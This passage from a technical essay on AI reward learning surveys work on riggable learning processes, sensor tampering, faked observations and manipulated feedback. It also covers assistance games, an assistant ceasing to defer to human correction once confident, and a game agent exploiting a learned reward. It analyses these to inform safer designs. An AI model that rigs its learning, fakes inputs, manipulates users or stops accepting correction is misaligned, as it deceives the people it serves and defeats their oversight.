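Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let $\bar R(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions the agent considers possible after $h$. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the agent's life, the expected value of $\bar R(h)$ is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The agent can still learn something surprising, but it cannot bias the expected result. Nudging violates this condition because it changes the expected reward function from 90% hard goal and 10% easy goal to the easy goal alone.

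The paper's running example is a child who lets a parent choose between two careers. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1, and the child adopts the recommendation of the first parent it asks. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what it believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and banking and medicine are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
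| Each parent independently recommends either career with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Riggable |

When the parents' answers are independent, the chance of hearing "banking" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a world where the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the career the child learns is right depends on which parent the child asks. The process is therefore influenceable, because the world alone does not determine the right career.

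An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that will play white or black according to a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two sides' reward functions without changing which side it will play. Either way, it has an even chance of getting the reward function that favours white. But after the swap, it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

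The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and it also proves a limited converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and so the same best behaviour, provided we can enlarge the set of possible environments and choose new reward functions. In the example of the child with independent parents, if both parents would say banking, the correct reward function in the matching process is 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's. This gives the right averages, but it isn't a plausible account of what the parents want.

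A riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a certain loss under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function, and the child knows that she will say banking and the father medicine. Asking her yields $10-1=9$ and asking him yields 1, so the child asks her. Yet this is a loss under both reward functions, since without asking her the child would get 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, whereas with any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the best policy to accept one.

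### What would the answer have been?

One remedy is to define the reward counterfactually. An agent told to maximise "the reward that somebody will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it learns nothing about its goal by forging the message.

To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a harmless default policy. The agent works out which reward function the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy, and pursues that reward function regardless of how it actually acts.

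Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would say. The standard agent believes the first parent it meets, and if it meets neither, it gives each career a weight of one half.

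| What the agent believes the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Avoids both and takes the money: expects 4.9, gets −0.1 | Fetches the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer: expects 5.2, gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

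In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second row, which is more worrying, the agent knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, so it asks neither and collects half credit for the money.

The paper stipulates that the mother's answer is correct and measures both agents against it, so the comparison is bound to favour the counterfactual agent. The experiment shows what behaviour the definitions imply, but it does not test whether an agent in a complicated world could predict what a person would have said under a policy the agent never followed.

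Preventing the agent from steering the answer also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers also have to define words such as "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply, and the paper does not provide those definitions.

### Treating the reward as evidence

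A person with a reward button wants to press it when things go well and have the machine work out what she likes, without having to specify a counterfactual. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep this convenience. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about a hidden utility function that scores states of the world.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers events: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor then reports reward $r$. $C$ covers the person's values. It starts from a prior $C(u)$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the score $r$. The value of an action is

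$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

By itself, this leaves the agent behaving like an ordinary reward maximiser. A reported reward of $r$ rules out every utility function that doesn't give the state a score of exactly $r$, so the inner sum is always $r$.

The paper illustrates the failure with chess. The agent can steer towards a neutral position or a loss, and it can set its sensor to report anything. It assigns probability $\tfrac23$ to a utility function that scores a loss at −1 and $\tfrac13$ to one that scores a loss at +1. Both score the neutral position at 0. The agent loses on purpose and sets the sensor to 1. Only the less likely utility function scores a loss at +1, so the agent becomes certain that its user wanted it to lose and values the loss at +1.

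Everitt and Hutter add a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, the two sets of beliefs give every reward the same probability:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The doctored sensor fails this test. $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, since the agent has rigged the sensor, while $C$ assigns it only $\tfrac13$. The nudge fails in the same way, because the machine is certain to hear the easy goal but assigns that goal a probability of only 0.1.

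For permitted actions, the expected belief about each utility function after the reward arrives equals the belief beforehand. Looking in the fridge should not make anyone expect milk, Everitt and Hutter explain, although finding milk there should convince them. The value then reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reported reward no longer enters the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. An honest loss is now worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The constraint's main attraction is that the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering.

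Everitt and Hutter checked the theorem in a model with twenty states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor modes: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The agent could move directly to any state, and there were ten possible utility functions. A reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent formed its beliefs about the person's values from two states that the experimenters knew to be honest. Under most settings, it allowed itself only actions that kept the sensor honest.

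The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that some permitted action always exists and that the two sets of beliefs agree exactly whenever the sensor is accurate, which is a strong requirement for beliefs learned from data. Everitt and Hutter do not know how well the result holds when the agreement is only approximate. The constraint also misses some faults. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, because the agent already expects a reward of 0 there. Everitt and Hutter argue that the agent would have no motive to break the sensor in this way, and they assume that sensors fail only when an agent deliberately tampers with them.

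Writing the simplified formula directly into the agent, without the constraint, causes problems over several steps. If the agent always used its original beliefs about the person's values, it would never learn. If it planned at each step with the beliefs it held then, it would have a reason to stop those beliefs from being updated, as an agent with a changing goal usually does. The constrained agent doesn't have this reason, because it plans with the beliefs it will have after learning.

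### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

A reward often comes from a program that takes in information about the world and returns a number. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt this process. It can tamper with the program, either by rewriting it or by influencing the feedback that trains it. It can also feed the program false information. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

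They look for these incentives in causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action through that thing to its reward. If every such path also passes through one of the agent's later actions, the only gain is information. The method can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

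An agent's action cannot affect its current reward function, so scoring plans with that function removes the incentive to replace it with one that gives higher rewards. The agent may still resist correction, as the grid world with rocks and diamonds showed.

Scoring plans this way doesn't stop the agent from falsifying its inputs. In another of their grid worlds, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in a goal area. On one tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its field of view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera. The highest-scoring plan is to cover all four visible squares with fakes and walk to the goal. The current reward function scores this plan as highly as any later function would, because its input shows four diamonds.

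To remove the incentive to fake inputs, Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that knows it has taped up four pictures of diamonds does not believe there are four diamonds. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and retraining the agent can change how it stores them. One version of its predictive model might record 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9,0.1)$, and the next version as $(0.1,0.9)$. A reward function built for the old order would then reward the opposite behaviour.

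| Design | Incentive it removes | Difficulty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Score plans by the current reward function | To change later reward functions | False inputs still pay |
| Score the agent's beliefs | To fake observations | The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly |
| Infer the intended reward function from people's behaviour | To change the learned goal | Somebody must specify how behaviour reflects the goal |
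| Use the reward function that a safe policy would have led to | To change the learned goal | The agent may ignore a correction that the safe policy would not have prompted |

Designers can combine several of these. But the guarantees can fail if other people can read the reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent. Everitt and colleagues derive their results from diagrams and small examples, and leave practical algorithms to later work.

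The last two designs are uninfluenceable, but they still give the agent a reason to seek information. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcibly interrogate the user. In the nudging example, acting without asking is worth 1.8 and acting on an honest answer is worth 2.8, so the agent would give up as much as 1.0 in value to get the answer. The user's distress restrains it only if the candidate goals assign negative value to that distress.

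### A shared payoff that only the human knows

Inferring the intended goal directly from people is the idea behind assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell set out the basic case in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one of three papers that Hadfield-Menell discusses on the podcast AXRP (2021). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from somebody's behaviour. The 2016 paper turns it into a game for two players, a human and a machine, who act in the same world and receive the same payoff:

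$$R(s,a^{H},a^{M};\theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^M$ are the human's and the machine's actions, and $\theta$ is what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the machine starts with only a prior over it and never observes the payoff, so it has to learn $\theta$ from what the human does.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains the attraction with an agent whose goal is in a sealed envelope. The agent guesses that the goal is to make paperclips and starts making them. When its owner says this is wrong, it stops, because her objection is evidence about the goal. An agent whose goal really was to make paperclips would treat her objection as an obstacle.

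The nudging example becomes an assistance game if $\theta$ is the user's true goal. The machine's best move is then to ask honestly, which has a value of 2.8. The user also has a reason to answer truthfully, because if she wants the hard goal and names the easy one, both players get 0. Nobody has to program the machine to ask or tell the human to teach. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) counts it as a strength of the framework that teaching and learning emerge from playing the game well.

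*AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (2025) also claims that assistance games remove incentives for deception. That is plausible when the human sees everything that matters, but the 2024 paper studies assistants that may have reason to interfere with what the human observes. For example, an assistant may want to know which of two coffees its user prefers. If she always buys the cheaper one, the assistant can't learn her taste from her purchases. It could learn it by hiding the prices for a day, and if it then buys the right coffee for years, the shared payoff may be higher. An assistant that shares her payoff has no motive to work against her, but it may still trick her when it expects the trick to benefit her.

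The framework's central assumption is the link between $\theta$ and behaviour. The machine needs to know how likely the human is to take each action given her goal. According to Everitt and colleagues, the 2016 paper suggests deriving this from a noisily rational human, who usually picks good actions and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. They object that this does not describe a person whose behaviour the machine has manipulated. The machine also cannot learn the right link from experience within the game, because it never observes her goal or the payoff.

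To see how much depends on the link, suppose the machine assumes that people name their true goal 95 per cent of the time, however it asks. If the user names the easy goal, the machine's belief in that goal rises from 0.1 to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.68.$$

A machine with one consistent model would not expect a nudge to affect her answer, so it would have no motive to nudge her. It could still do so by accident and be misled. As with the gap in Dewey's formula, the motive appears if a separate predictive component has learned from experience that nudges work. The machine then values the nudge at about 6.8 and an honest question at 2.66.

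Defenders of assistance games claim that a machine that plays the game optimally does not rig its learning, as judged by the prior the designer gave it. The prior and the rule for updating it can still be wrong, and defenders do not claim that writing down an assistance game makes a system safe.

### When the assistant has learned enough

The machine in the envelope story accepts correction because it is unsure of its goal, and it becomes more certain as it learns. Suppose it is considering a plan worth 10 if the human wants it and −20 if she does not. If the probability that she wants it is 0.6, going ahead has an expected value of −2. Letting her decide has an expected value of 6 if she never makes a mistake, so the machine waits for her decision.

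After years of observation, the probability is 0.999, so going ahead is worth 9.97. If she gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred, letting her decide is worth about 9.89, so the machine stops consulting her. This is the objection from fully updated deference, that a machine has no further reason to defer to a person once it has learned all it can from her.

If the machine is right to be sure of what a person wants, overruling her occasional mistakes helps her, but a machine that is sure and wrong is dangerous. When the prior gives the true goal no weight, more evidence only makes the machine more confident in the wrong goal that best fits the evidence. By the time somebody notices, the machine no longer treats objections as informative. A broad prior reduces this risk, but it also admits stranger candidate goals.

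### Does the assistant want the person or the recording?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that one of those strange candidates would win. They extend their argument about reward to assistants that learn from a person's behaviour. An assistant observes that behaviour only through cameras, microphones and keyboards, so the evidence fits both the hypothesis that the goal is what the person's actions express and the hypothesis that it is what the recorded actions express. An assistant that takes the second hypothesis seriously has a reason to control the recording, just as the reward maximiser had a reason to hold a card in front of its camera.

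According to a critical reply from 2026, this argument uses AIXI's way of ranking hypotheses, although AIXI does not solve the assistance game. The definition of an assistance game includes both the prior over goals and the link between goals and behaviour. If no candidate goal refers to recordings, no amount of evidence can lead the assistant to adopt one that does. The reply also criticises the argument's mismatch between an assistant at the theoretical limit of learning and human signals that are kept as crude as possible.

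The objection is reasonable, and another difference between the two settings supports it. The reward maximiser could try the card once and learn from the next reward which hypothesis was true, so over a long horizon even a faint suspicion was worth testing. An assistant that never sees its payoff cannot run that test, because a forged recording looks the same to it under either hypothesis. Suppose again that honest work is worth 0.9 per step on either hypothesis, and that forging the recording is worth 1 if the recording is what counts and 0 otherwise. Forgery then has the higher expected value only if the assistant gives the recording hypothesis a probability above 0.9, however long the horizon. The reward maximiser, which could run the test, needed a probability of only about 0.08 with a hundred steps left.

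A prior based on length could still pass that higher threshold. If a goal about the recording takes four fewer bits to describe than a goal about the person, it starts with sixteen times the weight, or about 94 per cent if these are the only two candidates. So the dispute depends on where the prior comes from. For a small game, a designer can write the list of goals by hand. An assistant that works among people needs concepts of a person and of what she wants. If it has to learn them from recorded data, somebody must still ensure that they refer to her.

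### A target that stays put

Such an assistant needs what Demski and Garrabrant call a stable pointer to value, an indirect reference to values the agent does not yet know that gives it no reason to interfere with how it learns them. Their drug example showed that reading the person accurately is not enough. If the target is whatever the user wants at the end, the agent can drug her into wanting something easier and expect to earn 10. It need not forge any evidence, because the easy goal really is her goal by then.

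The tests for honest learning detect a problem here only if the agent cannot change the thing it is supposed to learn. Everitt and Hutter assume that the person's utility function does not depend on the state of the world, and the basic assistance game keeps $\theta$ fixed. Under either assumption, the drug changes what the user says but not the preferences the agent is supposed to satisfy, so the agent no longer has a reason to use it. But real preferences do change, so making the assumption means choosing whose preferences count and when.

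If the designer fixes the target at what she wanted before the agent acted, the agent has to work it out from her behaviour, assuming her behaviour determines it. The agent then has a modest reason to leave her mind alone, because drugging her would spoil its best source of evidence, and in the nudging example an honest answer was worth 1.0. Once the agent has the answer, it no longer has that reason, and only the content of her goals still protects her.

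## Can preferences be recovered from what people do and say?

An assistance game includes an assumption about how a person's goals lead to her behaviour. If the designer instead expects the machine to learn this relationship from data, the machine must infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it from her behaviour alone.

### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a woman who can have tea, coffee or water takes the tea. She may like tea best. She may prefer coffee and have taken the tea by mistake, because she reaches for whichever cup is on the left. Or she may be perfectly anti-rational and always pick what she likes least.

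| How she chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Value of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best drink | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Takes the cup on the left | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Picks the worst drink | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the cups around would expose the habit of reaching left. But no experiment can distinguish the rational woman from the anti-rational one, because they make the same choice from every set of drinks. If the tea runs out, both take coffee. Yet a machine built to please them should bring tea to the rational woman and water to the anti-rational one.

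Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in general terms. A planner $p$ is a rule that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, so it includes a person's good sense, mistakes and biases. The learner sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$. Even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, every reward function still fits, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$.

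Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change a person's preferences. Observing a person in enough different environments resolves most other ambiguities if the person is fully rational, but more environments may not help if the person is irrational.

The possible loss is large. If the machine brings tea and the woman is anti-rational, it does as badly as it can, losing 2 compared with bringing water. Coffee limits the loss to 1 in either case, and no drink has a smaller maximum loss. Mindermann and Armstrong use an existing theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, in general, whatever a learner does without further assumptions, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

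### Why simplicity does not help

AIXI handles rival explanations by giving more weight to short programs, and one might hope that the same rule would pick out the right pair of planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest description of the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits. Any pair that fits must take about that much, since running the planner on the reward function gives the policy back. Three crude pairs come close to this minimum:

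- a planner that outputs her policy whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.

On these accounts she wants nothing, gets exactly what she wants at every moment, or fails at every moment. If her policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and 20 more are enough to build such a pair from it, the pair takes 1,020 bits. A sensible pair also has to record which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. If that adds 200 bits to the policy's 1,000, the sensible pair takes 1,200 bits, and each crude pair starts with $2^{180}$ times its weight.

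Simplicity doesn't help rule out the anti-rational reading either. The reversed planner $-p$ is defined by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, so $(-p,-R)$ produces the same policy as $(p,R)$, and its description is longer by at most a couple of minus signs. If those take 10 bits, neither pair can have more than about a thousand times the weight of the other, and no observation will change the ratio.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the results about the crude and reversed pairs. They argue only informally that a sensible pair is more complex, because defining "sensible" precisely would probably solve the problem. They point out that judgements of rationality depend on much besides the behaviour being judged. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational,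 and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. Asking the woman which choices were mistakes therefore gives the learner useful data, but the learner still has to interpret her answer, as it does the rest of her behaviour.

The result depends on the programming language, as AIXI's prior does. A language could be designed so that the right pair is the one-character program "0", but its designer would already have to know the right pair. The theorems hold for languages in which basic operations, such as negating a function, have short programs.

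### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly guess each other's preferences, and their guesses often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. A designer can choose among several such assumptions.

| Assumption | What it costs |
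|---|---|
| People choose what they prefer | Every failure looks intended |
| People usually choose what they prefer, with random errors | A repeated mistake looks like a preference |
| People are rational apart from a list of known biases | Biases missing from the list distort the result |
| People make good use of limited time and thought | Somebody has to model those limits correctly |

The version with random errors is the most common in machine learning. Under the usual formula, Boltzmann rationality, a person picks option $c$ with a probability proportional to $e^{bU(c)}$, where $U(c)$ is its expected utility and $b$ measures how reliably she chooses. Suppose the woman prefers coffee but takes tea on nine mornings out of ten because it stands on the left. With $b=1$, a learner that compares the two drinks infers that tea is worth $\ln 9\approx2.2$ more to her than coffee, and it becomes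 more confident in this wrong conclusion as it observes more mornings.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour the assumption about limited time and thought, known as resource rationality. For instance, it explains a habit as a way to avoid the effort of planning, so reaching left would be weak evidence of the woman's taste. It also gives more weight to decisions she made after thinking for longer. They suggest it may avoid the ambiguity that simplicity cannot resolve. If so, that is because it assumes people direct their thinking towards their goals. Limits on thought alone could not rule out anti-rationality, because finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best.

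Mindermann and Armstrong are less hopeful about a related idea, which treats biases as rational for the environments in which people evolved. They expect this to be extremely difficult in practice, and it would attribute evolution's goals to people. They do see a middle ground between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity, and hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

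### Preferences that contain forecasts

A person who reliably picks what she thinks best can still mislead a learner, because her choices depend on what she expects to happen. Developers often collect preferences by showing someone two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which is better. Under the standard method, they assume that she adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the one with the higher total.

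*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues that people judging a clip also consider what could happen after it ends. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a robot starts in cell 2 of a row of six, a treasure lies in cell 6, and each step scores −1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to cell 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right, to cell 4. The standard method counts only what happens in the clips, so A scores −1 and B scores −2, and the method predicts that people will favour A, even though it shows the robot moving away from the treasure.

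Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the future that the person expects from the final state $s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is what she wants and $V$ depends on what she believes. The treasure is five steps from cell 1 and two from cell 4, so A scores $-1-5=-6$ and B scores $-2-2=-4$. She chooses B. Another person mistakenly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, so he thinks the treasure is one step from cell 1. For him A scores $-1-1=-2$, and he chooses A even though he wants the same thing she does.

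An earlier proposal scored each step by how much worse it was than the best available step. That lets beliefs affect choices, but the learner must assume those beliefs are true. If the learner knows that the row does not wrap around, and assumes the man knows this too, it can explain his choice only by supposing he sees something valuable on the left.

Learning $r$ and $V$ together avoids this mistake under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete, infinite futures. The second is that she imagines how events will continue after each clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the futures she imagines following it. What she imagines can be false, but the clip must have no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. Marklund and Van Roy prove that some pair $(r,V)$ then accounts for all her choices between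 clips, and that in any such pair, $r$ ranks complete futures as she does. False beliefs can change $V$ a great deal, but they shift $r$ only by a constant, the average reward she expects in the long run. Subtracting the same constant from every step does not change the ranking.

The method was tested with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both. When the short clips they compared ended in different places, it needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same state speeds this up, because $V$ then cancels out.

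The simulated people chose by the same rule that the learner assumed, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people choose this way. The method also works for people who ignore the future, whose $V$ is zero. Like the alternatives, it fails if people both score steps by their shortfall from the best step and hold false beliefs about the world. It also relies on one of the tie-breaking assumptions, that people choose the clip they prefer more often than not. Given the anti-rational woman's choices, it would recover her reward function with the sign reversed.

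### Means mistaken for ends

If a learner leaves out $V$, the person's forecasts end up in the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

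One might expect little harm from confusing the two, since an agent that earns credit for useful intermediate steps should at least take those steps. Marklund and colleagues show that the harm can be as bad as possible. They say that a learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward with value if, after rescaling,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

where $V_*(s)$ is how much future reward state $s$ promises under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. The degree of conflation $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1.

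Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability $\varepsilon$ per step. The agent then reaches the instrumental state, which has a reward of −1, and where it can stay or move on to the terminal state. The terminal state has a large reward $M$ and leads straight back to the common state.

Let $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best an agent can do. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned function, staying in that state earns 5 per step, while going round earns only $105/102\approx1.03$. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

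With these numbers, a $\beta$ just above 0.02 is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$ will trap it. The agent is at risk when the real goal is hard to revisit and a step toward it is easy to repeat.

They also show how the standard method can produce the error. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and judge them by bootstrapped return. Two such steps differ only in the value of the state they lead to. The standard method has no term for expected value, so with unlimited data it learns a reward function that equals $V_*$ up to a constant. From longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

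In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The route to a key in the game leads over a ladder, and the learned reward was high near the top. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, since it could collect reward indefinitely, while completing the level would have ended the game.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a therapy program for people who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists ask such patients to resist washing for a minute, then for longer, and a program that learned from their transcripts might assign value to the short pauses themselves. Cured patients leave, so the program would score highest by its own measure by continually prompting one-minute pauses. In another example, people want a machine to shut down and reward steps toward shutdown, but the machine may keep taking such steps without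 ever shutting down. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions.

### Things that exist in someone's picture of the world

So far we have assumed that the person and the learner describe the world using the same states. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) point out that people may judge by states of their own, which the learner must then discover along with their preferences. John Wentworth describes a deeper version of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which gives the problem its name.

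Suppose an AI system shows somebody pictures from possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets no news coverage, so he doesn't notice it and ranks that world as high as the others. In another, he sees mass graves in a news broadcast and ranks that world low. The system may conclude that he wants such killings to stay out of the news.

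He cares whether people are being killed, and the pictures are only evidence about that. In Wentworth's terms, his values are a function of latent variables, which are things he infers from what he sees and hears using his mental model of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. Having him rank the system's actions instead of pictures would help only if he could work out the consequences of those actions. Some may involve things he has no concept of, just as a premodern thinker would have no concept of genetic engineering.

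Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour doesn't reveal how much he values things he can't affect. For example, his utility might be $x+wy$, where $x$ is how his own life goes, $y$ is the happiness of people he will never affect, and $w$ is how much he cares about them. His actions change only $x$, so he behaves the same way whether $w$ is 0 or 10. This matters most for a powerful assistant, which may be able to affect those people and would then need to know $w$.

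His mental model may also contain things that do not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. The system will predict poorly if it plans with that person's model of the world, but a better model may contain nothing that his values refer to. De Blanc's agent faced a similar problem with its own goal, but here the goal belongs to somebody else, and the system can't inspect that person's model.

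Wentworth thinks many human concepts will carry over to a very different mind. Such a mind would have reason to notice the pattern we call "tree", because it repeats across the Earth and examining one tree helps to predict others. For concepts that don't carry over, one commenter on his post suggests that a system could try to learn people's own views about how to revise their values when something they valued turns out not to exist, instead of applying a translation rule from outside. People have long experience of this, but the system would still have to infer their views from behaviour, which is ambiguous.

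### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a learner should look for preferences at all. A preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons. It can stand for a disposition to choose, a feeling of liking or a considered judgement. They call preference a thin concept, unlike thick ones such as health, beauty and honesty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. When people need a preference, they construct it from values like these, so a system that has learned only the resulting preferences may be unable to extend them to a new kind of option.

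People also leave some options unranked. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, a small payment for moving would decide the choice, but it may not. A utility function gives each option a number, so it cannot represent this missing ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which people first evaluate the options by each value separately, then weigh the values against each other as far as they can, and then act on a ranking that may be incomplete.

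Those who want to keep preferences as the target can accept most of this. Instead of raw choices, they can use the preferences a person would have if she were better informed and had thought for longer, and they can build the utility function from her values, with health and honesty as separate inputs. Her reasons then affect the score, even though the score is a single number. An agent choosing between two plans also needs some way to compare them, whatever theory of value its designers hold.

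Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see considerable merit in this version. They accept a single score for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. But they object to using one for an assistant that helps with a whole life, because it still makes all values comparable. They add that better information does not settle whose preferences count when somebody's values really change, a difficulty the present verdict also faces.

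The reply answers the charge of thinness fairly well, because a considered judgement can draw on any reason a person has. It deals less well with gaps in a person's preferences. An agent that scores both countries must supply a number the woman does not have, and its choice then depends on that number. The agent could leave such decisions to her, but only if its model records the gap.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that fit a system's role, such as those of a good assistant. The people concerned would negotiate and agree on these standards. An explicit agreement would give designers firmer guidance than guesses about one person's mind. But a system would still have to interpret the agreement in cases nobody discussed, and its evidence about what people meant would again be what they do and say.

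## Can what people want be defined mathematically before the agent acts?

An agent that learns what people want by watching them relies on evidence that it can change and that fits several accounts of their wishes. Some researchers would instead write the goal down beforehand, as a mathematical expression that has a definite value even though nobody can evaluate it yet. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, compares such an expression to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute. Nothing a machine does to the world will change that number, and a machine with such a goal can only try to estimate it.

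This approach is known as indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility $U(w)$ of a possible world $w$ is how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The AI then takes the action $a$ with the highest $\mathbb E[U(w)\mid do(a)]$. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same aim, but Yudkowsky described it in words. The designs below try to replace "idealised reflection" with something a computer with unlimited power could calculate.

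### A brain with centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

Researchers first collect detailed data about one person's brain. The definition then takes the simplest system that matches the data. If $x_i$ are the recorded inputs to the brain and $y_i$ its recorded outputs, the model of the person is, in outline,

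$$H:=\arg\min_q\{\ell(q)\;:\;q(x_i)=y_i\text{ for every }i\}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is again the length of program $q$. Nobody has to find this program for the definition to pick it out.

The definition next puts $H$ in an imaginary environment $E$. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the virtual person has a large amount of computing power and can create copies of herself. She can spend centuries on the question of what is good and divide the work among her copies. At the end she reports a value function, and that report is the machine's goal:

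$$U:=\text{the report of }H\text{ in }E$$

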